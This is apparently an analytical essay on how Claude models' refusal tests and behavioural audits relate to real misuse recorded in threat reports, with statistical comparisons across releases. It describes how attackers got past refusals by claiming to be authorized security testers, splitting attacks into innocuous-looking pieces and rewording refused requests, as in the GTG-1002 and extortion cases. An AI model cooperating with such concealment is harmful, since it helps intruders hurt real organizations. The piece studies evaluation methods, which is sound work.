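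In one of these conversations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 repeatedly declined to build a list of supporters with invented identities, but described how someone could construct one while declining. A grader that records only whether the model refused would miss that description.

Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 in the simulated campaign and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, and that the trained model regressed on influence operations in multi-turn chat tests. These changes are more worrying together than alone, because a user who persists over several turns may get the model's help more often, and that help may be more effective.

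### When a score becomes a threshold

Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

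In July, Anthropic judged that the helpful-only Opus 5 was "well below" the capability needed for an autonomous operation and would need substantial human direction for many steps. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, with the model scoring at or near the maximum, and because Claude simulated the people the campaign targeted.

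The second reason is a good one, because a simulated voter can't show whether a real person would come to trust a fake account, or still hold a changed belief a month later. But saturation is a poor reason to doubt that a model has reached a threshold, since a model far above the threshold would also score near the maximum. Saturation is a reason to build a harder test. Anthropic had made this one harder less than six weeks earlier, which suggests that such tests can quickly stop being useful.

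The scores are also hard to reconcile with the verdicts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points apart out of 32 on domestic polarization, yet Anthropic considered Opus 5 well below the needed capability and placed Mythos 5.1 in the Tier 2 range. The gap on voter suppression was wider, at 6 points. Anthropic may have relied on which steps the models failed, since one missing skill can make a campaign fail. A breakdown of the 32 points would let readers check this.

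### How the audit produces its misuse score

The automated behavioral audit covers about 1,600 scenarios, each in less depth than the two in the campaign test. Most of the scenario descriptions are handwritten. Some scenarios involve attempted misuse, some give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine work. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions per model, about two for each scenario.

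An investigator model turns the description into a situation. It can write the system prompt, play the user, provide tools, and make up their results. In some sessions the tested model works on a real but isolated computer, through a Linux desktop or Claude Code. The investigator can also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent with access to a company's accounts to redirect a supplier's payments to the user's own bank account. When the agent refuses, the investigator rewinds to before the request and has the user claim to be an authorized auditor and ask again. Real users also adapt their requests after a refusal, which a fixed list of prompts can't simulate.

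A judge model then reads the transcript and gives it a score of up to 10 on each of several dozen dimensions. The payment example could count toward cooperation with human misuse, fraud, and accepting unverifiable authorization (treating a claim of permission as proven). For Opus 5, the judge was Mythos 5, and the investigators were a Mythos model and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8. A helpful-only model is useful as an investigator because a model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse to play someone who makes them.

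The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finances gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic averages each dimension's scores over all the sessions, so the average for cooperation with misuse includes many sessions in which nobody attempted misuse.

A small difference on Anthropic's charts can reflect a large difference in behavior toward malicious users. For example, if the scale starts at 1 and one session in five contains an attempt at misuse, a model that scores 3 in those sessions and 1 in the rest would average 1.4. If its score in the misuse sessions doubled to 6, the average would rise only to 2.0. Readers also cannot convert the score into a share of successful attempts. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are difficult to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models.

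Unlike Anthropic's computer-use test, the audit also measures over-refusal in the same sessions. Opus 5 over-refused less than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain why it cooperated less with misuse than they did. It over-refused slightly more than Mythos 5, so general caution may explain part of the difference in cooperation between those two models.

### The audit in recent cards

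The audit keeps changing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of an earlier version, describes 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios and roughly 30 dimensions. The same model could get a different average with a different mix of scenarios, so scores can be safely compared only within one card.

In July, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than every other model Anthropic tested. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, a stronger model, cooperated with human misuse and accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 had also scored higher than Opus 5 in the simulated influence campaign. On the broader measure of misaligned behavior, it did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

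Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model to date. These scores don't establish that it cooperates less with misuse than Opus 5 does, because the audit also covers honesty, recklessness and other behavior. The announcement emphasizes that the model is less likely to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its limits. These improvements mainly protect honest users, and Opus 5.5 did comparatively poorly in the refusal tests for coding and computer use.

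Anthropic also audited Opus 5 with its product safeguards on, in about 1,000 sessions. When a classifier flags a request, the system may end the conversation or pass it to Opus 4.8. These handoffs made the results slightly worse on several dimensions, including disallowed cyberoffense, because Opus 4.8 is more willing to help than Opus 5. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer, since the help comes from a less capable model. That is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it because, as Anthropic notes, at scores this low such dimensions mostly measure willingness to help and not how useful the help would be.

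### The disagreement over Opus 5

In the July coding test, Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, although the audit found both of those models more cooperative with misuse. Much of the coding result could be due to chance. The test has only 61 malicious prompts, so always helping with one prompt instead of always refusing it would lower a model's score by 1.6 points. Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 by the equivalent of less than one prompt and Sonnet 5 by about two. But when Anthropic re-scored the models in September, Opus 5 trailed both by about four. The two rounds presumably shared most of their prompts, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, but it does make chance a less likely explanation.

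Opus 5 may do better on the audit because the audit covers more kinds of misuse. It could be slightly worse than the other models on malware but much better on fraud, weapons and surveillance, which would put it ahead on average. The computer-use results fit this explanation, since Opus 5 refused far more of those tasks than Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5 did. The September results show the same pattern. Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 5 but fewer computer-use tasks, and it also did worse on the audit.

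Breadth can't be the whole explanation, however, because the two tests give conflicting results on cybersecurity itself. The audit scores disallowed cyberoffense separately, and according to Anthropic, Opus 5 did better on that score than previously released models even with the safeguards on, and better still without them.

Part of the reason may be that the two tests define prohibited help differently. The audit's cyber score counts only help with no dual use, which the judge decides case by case. The coding test has a fixed list of prohibited requests, including some for software that monitors people without their consent. A model that gives users the benefit of the doubt on borderline requests would lose points in the coding test but few in the audit. Opus 5 fits that description, since it also helped with almost every permitted request in the coding test.

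The grading also differs, because the audit's judge uses a 10-point scale and can distinguish a harmless fragment from a finished tool. If Opus 5 helped slightly more often but gave less help each time, it would score worse on the coding test and better on the audit.

Opus 5 may also do better in the audit because it has more context. The purpose of a coding prompt has to be clear quickly, whereas a session gives the model time to become suspicious. In its election tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 more consistently recognized when an innocent-looking part of a request could serve a harmful purpose. For example, it declined to write fictional people's reactions to a debate because the reactions could be used as templates for a fake grassroots campaign.

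Alternatively, the judge may be too lenient. Mythos 5 comes from the same developer as the models it scored and may apply the same standard for acceptable help as they do. If it consistently rated the kind of borderline coding help that Opus 5 gives as acceptable, more sessions wouldn't correct the error. The audit would also score a model too favorably if the model recognized the test and behaved better because of it.

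Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations without new scenarios by having the audit's judge score the 610 malicious coding runs and the coding test's grader classify the audit's cyber sessions. If swapping the graders also swapped the rankings, the disagreement would be about what counts as misuse, whereas unchanged rankings would mean that Opus 5 behaves differently in the two settings.

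Until then, the coding test is better evidence of how often a coding agent will refuse openly malicious requests, and Opus 5 does no better on it than Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. For an agent that handles many kinds of work, the audit and the computer-use test together are reasonable evidence that Opus 5 helps malicious users less than the other two models do.

Neither test provides much evidence about rare, severe failures. If a model gave catastrophic help once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of 3,200 would miss it about 73 percent of the time, even if every session gave it the opportunity. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the September assessment, and the model pointed out that the scenarios gave limited coverage to certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of sessions.

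### Similar tests at other developers

The closest published counterpart to Anthropic's audit is the one in xAI's Grok 4.20 card. It reports rates of cooperation with misuse, which are easier to interpret than an average on a 10-point scale. But the two companies' results can't be combined into a ranking, because each company wrote its own scenarios and chose its own judge.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's system card for that model thin compared with Anthropic's recent ones. The OpenAI tests he discusses cover topics including prohibited content, accidental deletion of data, confirmations and jailbreaks. He wants every developer to run any safety test that another runs, which would make the results comparable.

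An outside group could run the automated audit more easily than the influence-campaign evaluation. With its own investigator and judge, it could audit any model it can reach through an API, but the influence-campaign evaluation needs a helpful-only model, which has to come from the developer. Anthropic gives external evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Comparing several companies' models on the influence-campaign evaluation would require all of them to provide helpful-only models.

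## Misuse recorded after release

In their threat reports, Anthropic and OpenAI describe users they banned for misuse involving malware, surveillance, scams and fake social media accounts. The test prompts cover similar subjects, but real misuse often takes a different form. In the most serious cases, users gave a false reason, divided the work into pieces, or reworded a request after a refusal, and they rarely stated a criminal plan in a single request. A model that refuses 90 percent of openly malicious prompts may do much worse against such users.

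### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code in the summer of 2025 to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, and extracted and sorted records. It also analyzed victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

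The report gives no percentage for the model's share of the work. In an interview with The Verge, quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". He probably meant that Claude took part in every stage, not that it worked alone. The user had supplied preferred methods and rules for choosing targets, and Anthropic wrote three months later that humans had still been directing this kind of operation.

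The user's standing instructions to the agent included a cover story about authorized security testing. This could explain why Claude scanned and entered networks, since testers do the same, but it can't explain the ransom notes. No legitimate tester threatens to release patient records, so the harmful purpose was clear by that stage.

Anthropic doesn't name the model, but Claude Sonnet 4 was available at the time. In the Claude Code test, Sonnet 4 refused 80 percent of overt requests without safeguards and almost 99 percent with them. If those rates carried over to this operation, the notes should have been hard to obtain. One possible explanation is that the test requests stated the harm early, whereas the extortion came after a long stretch of work the model had already accepted. The user may also have kept retrying. Outsiders can't check either explanation, because the report prints simulated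 prompts and outputs, not the original logs.

Anthropic doesn't say how it first noticed the operation. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity, and added another detection method.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The second case is a better example of concealment. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

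The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They had also built software that kept track of the overall attack and gave separate instances of Claude Code small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. There are several reasons to treat the estimate cautiously:

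- "Tactical work" seems to exclude choosing the targets and building the software that ran the campaign, both of which took human skill.
- Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. If the operators planned or checked results elsewhere, that work is missing from the estimate.
- Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work. Somebody had to check its claims.
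- In two worked examples, Claude spent between one and six hours on a task and a human spent between 2 and 20 minutes. This puts the human share of the time at about 1 to 14 percent, but a few minutes spent deciding whether to attack may matter more than an hour of scanning.

The exact share of the work Claude did matters for judging how much it added to the group's abilities. It matters much less for judging refusals, because Claude would still have helped break into real organizations even if it had done only half the work.

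Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained, and the company spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Model refusals had not stopped the campaign, and the group had already entered some of its targets' systems by the time Anthropic detected it.

The November report doesn't name the model either. The campaign came before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet 4 is again a reasonable comparison. Sonnet 4 refused 77 percent of covert coding requests without safeguards and 95 percent with them. But in that test, the model could discover the deception by reading a malicious file. GTG-1002 gave its model ordinary security tasks and lied about who had authorized them, so the model may have had no comparable evidence of the deception.

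Many of GTG-1002's requests, such as those to map a network, would belong in the permitted half of Anthropic's 2026 coding test if judged one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 helped with nearly every prompt in that half. Honest defenders need this kind of help, but it also covers much of what GTG-1002 needed.

### Why concealment works

A model can base a refusal only on the evidence it has. A request for ransomware is enough to justify refusing, but an intruder and a network's owner could use the same words to ask for a list of the services running on the network. Refusing all such requests would mostly turn away honest users, and more safety training can't help unless something else in the conversation distinguishes intruders from owners.

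Users can also get around refusals by dividing the work into separate requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of requests that openly ask for a piece of spyware, but only 5 percent of requests for each of ten ordinary-looking components. If the refusals are independent, the model will accept all ten component requests on the first attempt about 60 percent of the time. A user who rewords the refused requests will succeed more often.

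Refusals still somewhat hinder a user who splits an attack into pieces, because that user has to know how the pieces fit together and check that each one works. GTG-1002 had the resources to build software for this. Less capable criminals may have struggled to do so in 2025, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes public attack frameworks that now provide much of the same structure to anyone who downloads them.

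Account monitoring can compare requests across sessions, which a model with access to only one session can't do, but users have evaded this monitoring too. According to Anthropic, one person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the credentials paying customers use to access the model. His traffic was mixed with the customers', so banning the account would also have affected the victim.

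A ban can also come too late to stop a system that a coding agent has already helped build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state's intelligence service. Banning him stopped his design work with Claude, but the finished platform runs on local models and continued to operate.

### What Claude refused in 2026

The September 2026 report is unusually useful because it describes some of the refusals as well as the harm. It covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. In several cases, Claude turned down the most explicit request and then helped with something close to it:

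| Case | What Claude or its safeguards refused | What the user still obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer (GTG-30006) | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Spyware and phishing tools, built in smaller pieces |
| Iranian surveillance units (GTG-34007) | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Much of the software used to identify and profile people |
| Chinese local security personnel (GTG-14021) | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Guidance naming ten private citizens as targets, after another prompt |
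| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia (GTG-84005) | Several requests, including some involving a defamatory dossier | Further work on the same capability, under milder wording |
| Weapons developers in Yemen (GTG-87001) | Many requests related to guided weapons | Guidance software for a rocket, which apparently failed in its field test |

The malware developer's case comes closest to giving a refusal rate from real use. Claude refused nine out of ten requests, close to the 89 percent that Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 scored on malicious coding prompts in July 2026. The match may be a coincidence. The developer used free accounts on Claude.ai and may not have used Claude Code, and Anthropic gives neither the model nor the number of requests. The case suggests that the coding test can indicate fairly well how models respond to openly malicious requests, but does not measure how a user gets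 the same tools by other means. Anthropic says only that its safeguards were less consistent when the work was divided.

Some users didn't need to hide anything. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Some of the cases in the table would therefore count as ordinary refusal failures on a fixed test.

### How closely the subjects match

The evidence on cybercrime goes beyond individual cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified what 832 banned accounts had done between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80 percent had misused Claude Code, and 560 accounts, or two-thirds, had developed malware. The coding tests cover both Claude Code and malware development, the most common request.

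The evaluations cover the most dangerous use less well. Only 54 of the accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network they had entered. Their average risk score was 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. GTG-1002 scored 100, although many medium-risk accounts used at least as many distinct techniques. It differed in how it chained the techniques together, which a test of separate prompts can't measure.

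Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. But the accounts increasingly used Claude for work inside networks, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

Anthropic's 112 computer-use tasks also have close counterparts in real cases. According to Anthropic, the Malaysian platform's operators requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which resembles the task with the inflated visitor counter. A commercial surveillance firm gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, which resembles the gambling-forum task. However, the real cases were parts of projects lasting weeks or months.

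Evaluations of influence operations resemble recorded misuse less closely. Anthropic's simulated campaign scores a model mostly on acquiring accounts, avoiding bans and adapting its posts. In the nine real operations in the September report, producing content was rarely the obstacle. One French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little visible engagement from real readers. Established state media gave the operations their widest genuine reach. A high score in the simulation may therefore overstate the influence an operator would gain, until someone shows that a model can attract a real audience.

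### Cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's cases have similar aims but provide less evidence about agents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams and other frauds, covert influence operations, and Chinese "cyber special operations". Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes the misuse as involving ChatGPT and API access. If a scammer gets a chatbot to write messages and then sends them by hand, the case doesn't show whether an agent would send them.

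In an earlier case, OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals who were trying to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords. At about the same time, OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). That is compatible with Anthropic's findings about GTG-1002, which relied mostly on standard tools and gained mainly speed and labor from Claude.

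OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may use different models at different points in an operation. This is a problem for every developer's refusal tests. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller whose platform automatically sent prompts to a competitor's more permissive model whenever Claude refused them. For that platform's users, the effective refusal rate depended on the most permissive model available, regardless of how often Claude refused.

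### Changes to the tests

Most of the responses Anthropic lists for these cases concern safeguards rather than tests. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. By June 2026, its most capable models had safeguards that block prohibited cyber requests as they arrive. Anthropic also planned to use the failures in the Chinese surveillance cases to train its models.

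The published refusal tests have not changed in the same way. Later versions of the coding test no longer give separate results for covert requests, and they still score each prompt on its own. The automated audit is closer to the real cases because it scores models on accepting claims of authorization they can't verify, and both 2025 attackers claimed to be authorized testers. But its averaged score doesn't show how often such a claim gets a model to help an intruder.

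Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also built new evaluations alongside the September report. They test how well models can develop conventional weapons and locate people from fragmentary information, rather than whether models refuse to do so.

A test closer to the recorded cases would spread one harmful project over many sessions and grade how much of the finished product the model had built by the end. It would also need a matching legitimate project to measure over-refusal.

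### Limits of the evidence

Threat reports cover only misuse that developers detected. They presumably omit the users who hid their purpose best, so they may understate how well concealment works. Anthropic found some influence operations only because others pointed to them, including a research group tracking Russia's Wagner network and, in a Kenyan case, OpenAI.

Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because Anthropic knew enough about each account to classify the techniques used, which probably favors longer and more elaborate operations. The proportions in either source can't be applied to all malicious users.

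The reports also don't give a total number of attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, but these could be most of the networks that tried or a tiny fraction of them. Without the total, nobody can calculate a refusal rate from the cases, and system cards don't supply the missing usage data. The near-absence of Claude Fable and Mythos models from the September report is also hard to interpret. Anthropic credits strong safeguards, but restricted access to the Mythos models also gave malicious users fewer opportunities.

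Outsiders can check some reports better than others. The November 2025 report on GTG-1002 gives defenders no internet addresses or malware signatures to look for. The September 2026 report provides such indicators for many cases, and independent investigators had already documented parts of several. Microsoft, for example, had described how one Russian espionage group infected hotel guests' devices. These independent findings support Anthropic's account of the attacks, but not its estimates of how much Claude contributed.

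Threat reports also largely miss the misuse that refusals prevent. Someone who asks an agent for ransomware and gives up after a refusal will probably never appear in a case study. The reports are therefore good evidence that determined users can get past refusals, but they reveal almost nothing about how many less determined users gave up.

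## Whether refusal rates rose from one release to the next

Refusal rates have not risen steadily. In twelve comparisons between a Claude model and its predecessor, each within a single card or summary, the rate clearly rose in six, hardly changed in five and fell in one. Claude Opus 5.5 later refused far fewer harmful computer tasks than Claude Opus 5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its measured refusal rate for malicious coding requests was also lower, at 81 percent compared with 89 percent for Opus 5, mostly because the test changed.

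Only Anthropic has published enough rates to study the question in detail. The refusal rate for OpenAI's Operator rose from 97 to 100 percent before OpenAI changed the categories, and xAI's results on AgentHarm got worse.

### Why old scores change

A new system card usually includes scores for earlier models, normally from the same version of the test. When scores come from different cards, a difference can be due to the model, the test or both. In the Opus 5 card and again in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that earlier models' Claude Code results differ from those in previous cards because it updated the evaluation. The computer-use tables in both cards have no such note.

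The updates affect models unequally, so no single correction would make old and new cards comparable. Between July and September, the coding refusal rate fell by 5.4 points for Opus 5 and 1.7 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but rose by about half a point for Claude Mythos 5. Between the Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 cards, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 5.8 points, while Sonnet 5's stayed the same.

Refusal rates rose partly because new tasks were added to the tests. *Claude Code*, an outside summary of results from the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview refused 96.72 percent of malicious coding requests, compared with 83.31 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It attributes part of the gain to newly added ransomware requests that the earlier models had handled badly. Adding such requests lowers the earlier models' scores even though those models haven't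 changed.

Adding requests to an evaluation between releases may exaggerate progress. Suppose a developer adds requests that its current models fail to refuse and trains the next model to refuse them. The next system card will show a large gain on a test built partly from the old models' mistakes. The improvement is real, but it would probably be smaller on a random sample of malicious requests.

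Even models in the same card aren't always tested under the same conditions. Of the three models in the Mythos Preview comparison, only Sonnet 4.6 had the reminder to check files for malicious code. If the reminder made Sonnet 4.6 more likely to refuse, the gap between that model and Mythos Preview would have been wider under equal conditions.

An unintended change in settings can also change a score. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan, a security company that tests its models for prompt injection, had found an error in results for earlier cards. A new default in Anthropic's API had switched on thinking in runs labeled "without thinking". The correction concerned prompt injection, not misuse, but Anthropic's computer-use rates for Opus and Sonnet models average runs with and without thinking, so they depend on the same setting.

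### Three scores for Claude Haiku 4.5

Reported refusal rates can differ considerably for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 72.32 percent of harmful computer tasks in November 2025, but only 58.9 percent in Anthropic's October 2026 summary. Second-hand accounts of the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 put the rate at 77.68 percent. That figure is less certain than the other two, but it fits the February method, which ran 112 tasks both with and without thinking, because 174 refusals in those 224 attempts would give 77.68 percent.

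Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6 percent of the tasks, 24 points above the October score for Haiku 4.5 but only 5 points above the February one. The October comparison is better because Anthropic reports both models' results together.

The fall from 77.68 to 58.9 percent, about 19 points, is too large to be explained by chance. If Anthropic had repeated the test on the same model, the two results would rarely have differed by more than 11 points.

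The thinking setting doesn't easily explain it either. If the November score came from one mode and the February score averaged both, the other mode must have scored about 83 percent, and no weighted average of 72 and 83 percent is as low as 59.

The remaining possible causes are changes to the tasks, the harness or the grader. A stricter grader might, for example, count a model as compliant if it collected half of someone's personal data before stopping. Anthropic gives no reason for the new score, so the cause is unknown.

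The test more likely changed between February and mid-2026 than that autumn. Anthropic used the same 112 tasks in the Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards, which run from mid-2026 to September. Mythos 5.1 then appeared in both September and October, and its rate rose from 85.71 to 87.5 percent, a difference of two tasks. If the test had become harder overall that autumn, the rate should have fallen. An earlier change would have been hard to notice because the February comparison has no model in common with those in the Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 cards.

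Opus 4.6 refused 88.34 percent of computer tasks in February, and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70 percent a few months later. If the test became harder in between, Opus 4.8 may have been no worse at refusing than Opus 4.6.

### How large the margins are

Chance affects a refusal rate in two ways. A model may respond differently when a developer reruns the same prompts, which matters for whether its behavior changed on this test. It may also do better or worse on other prompts of the same kind. Most readers want to know whether the model refuses malicious requests more often in general, and that answer depends on this second kind of variation.

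For the Claude Code test, with 61 malicious prompts run ten times each, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)(1 + 9r) / 610]

where p is the refusal rate and r measures how strongly the ten runs of a prompt agree with one another, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). For Opus 5's 89.00 percent, the margin is:

- 2.5 points if r is 0, so that every run counts as a separate observation;
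- 5.8 points if r is 0.5;
- 7.9 points if r is 1, in which case the ten runs of a prompt provide no more information than one.

The true value of r is probably well above 0, because a model tends to treat the same request in a similar way each time. The 2.5-point margin is therefore probably too narrow for judging how Opus 5 handles malicious code in general. The computer-use test has 112 tasks and fewer repeats. If each task counts once, its margin is about 4.5 points for Opus 5's 93.75 percent and 7.5 points for Opus 5.5's 79.5 percent.

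Anthropic publishes margins of error for many of its chat tests. For the 120 election conversations, Opus 5's result of 91 percent has a published margin of 4 points. The margin would be about 5 points if all the conversations were treated as independent, and about 16 if each of the 12 scenarios counted as a single observation. The published margin therefore seems to reflect how much the result would vary if Anthropic ran the same 12 scenarios again, and is little guide to how Opus 5 would do on new ones.

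### Comparisons within one card

The table below compares newer models with their predecessors on the same version of a test. The margins of error are cautious because they count each prompt or task once, however often Anthropic ran it. They also don't account for both models being tested on the same prompts, which would usually make a comparison more precise. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, an article about the Opus 4.6 card, also gives the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

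| Published | Older and newer model | Test | Change in refusal rate (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | 150 prohibited coding requests | +9.4 | 5.3 |
| Nov. 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | Computer use | +21.4 | 10.5 |
| Feb. 2026 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Computer use | −0.1 | 8.4 |
| Mid-2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | +15.8 | 12.5 |
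| Mid-2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | Computer use | −0.1 | 9.4 |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Computer use | −8.0 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Claude Code | −0.4 | 11.0 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Computer use | +12.1 | 8.4 |
| Sept. 2026 | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 | Claude Code | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Sept. 2026 | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 | Computer use | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Oct. 2026 | Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 | Claude Code | +17.7 | 14.9 |
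| Oct. 2026 | Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 | Computer use | +23.7 | 11.5 |

The six clear gains can't all be luck, because with twelve comparisons one would expect fewer than one to cross its margin by chance. A single crossing could be chance, however, so the one fall, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, is weak evidence of a real decline, especially as it crosses its margin by only a tenth of a point.

The five flat results are weak evidence that nothing changed, because in each case the newer model could be eight points better or worse than its predecessor without the test reliably showing it.

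Sonnet 5's gain on coding came with more over-refusal. The commentary *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* calls Sonnet 4.5's improvement on openly malicious code "suspiciously strong" and notes that the model got worse on covert requests. That drop would be the largest change in the table, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate its margin of error without the number of prompts. Only Haiku 5.5 clearly improved on the earlier model in its pair on both coding and computer use, and that model, Haiku 4.5, had the lowest starting scores.

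Most of the large gains in refusal rate came when the older model's rate was relatively low. On the two current tests, the rate rose by 12 to 24 points when the older model had refused less than 82 percent of requests, and never rose when it had refused more than 84 percent. This may be because the requests that those models still accepted are harder to recognize as harmful, or because Anthropic considers some of them borderline and doesn't try very hard to make its models refuse them.

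### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

Opus 5 refused 89.0 percent of malicious coding requests, according to its system card, and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0 percent, according to the October summary, an apparent fall of 8 points. The margin of error on this difference is 4 points if all runs are independent and almost 13 if the ten runs of each prompt always agree. The fall would be distinguishable from chance only if r, the correlation between runs of the same prompt, were below about 0.34.

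The comparison also uses two versions of the test. Anthropic re-scored Opus 5 at 83.6 percent on September 1, three weeks before it released Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored only 2.6 points lower than that, which is within the margin of error even if every run is independent.

Opus 5 scored 89.0 percent on the old test and later 83.6 percent. This gap accounts for most of the apparent fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Repeating the old test is unlikely to have produced so large a difference, since results from identical tests would rarely differ by more than about 4 points.

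Mythos 5.1 has scores from both September and October, so Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also be compared through it. Opus 5's refusal rate for malicious coding requests was 6.7 points lower than Mythos 5.1's in September, and Opus 5.5's was 7.5 points lower in October. If any change to the test affected all three models equally, Opus 5.5 did less than a point worse than Opus 5. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic still ranks the model last among those it evaluated on refusing malicious requests, so there may have been a small decline, but there is no good evidence of a large one.

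On computer use, by contrast, the refusal rate fell from 93.75 percent for Opus 5 to 79.5 percent for Opus 5.5, equivalent to 7 and 23 failures to refuse out of 112 tasks. The difference is 14.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.7 points.

The tasks were apparently the same for both models, so the results can also be compared task by task. If Opus 5.5 failed every task that Opus 5 failed, it also failed 16 that Opus 5 passed. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 16 to 0 less than once in 10,000 times. If the two models failed entirely different tasks, Opus 5.5 failed 23 that Opus 5 passed and passed 7 that Opus 5 failed, a split that chance would produce about once in 200 times. Both calculations assume one attempt per task, and the true overlap presumably lies between these two cases.

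Re-scoring doesn't seem to explain this drop. In September, Anthropic again reported a rate of 93.75 percent for Opus 5, 8 points above Mythos 5.1. In October, Opus 5.5 was 8 points below Mythos 5.1. Haiku 4.5's scores show that a change in the test can affect one model much more than another, so a direct comparison on one version of the test would be better. But a test change would have to lower Opus 5.5's score by about 16 points relative to Mythos 5.1 to account for the whole difference.

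The thinking setting could account for part of the difference. Opus 5's rate averages runs with and without thinking, but developers can't switch thinking off in Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). If Opus 5 refused every task without thinking, it must have refused 87.5 percent with thinking to average 93.75 percent. Even in this extreme case, Opus 5.5's rate would be 8 points lower than that, although a difference of that size could be chance. If Opus 5 did about equally well in both modes, the setting accounts for none of the difference.

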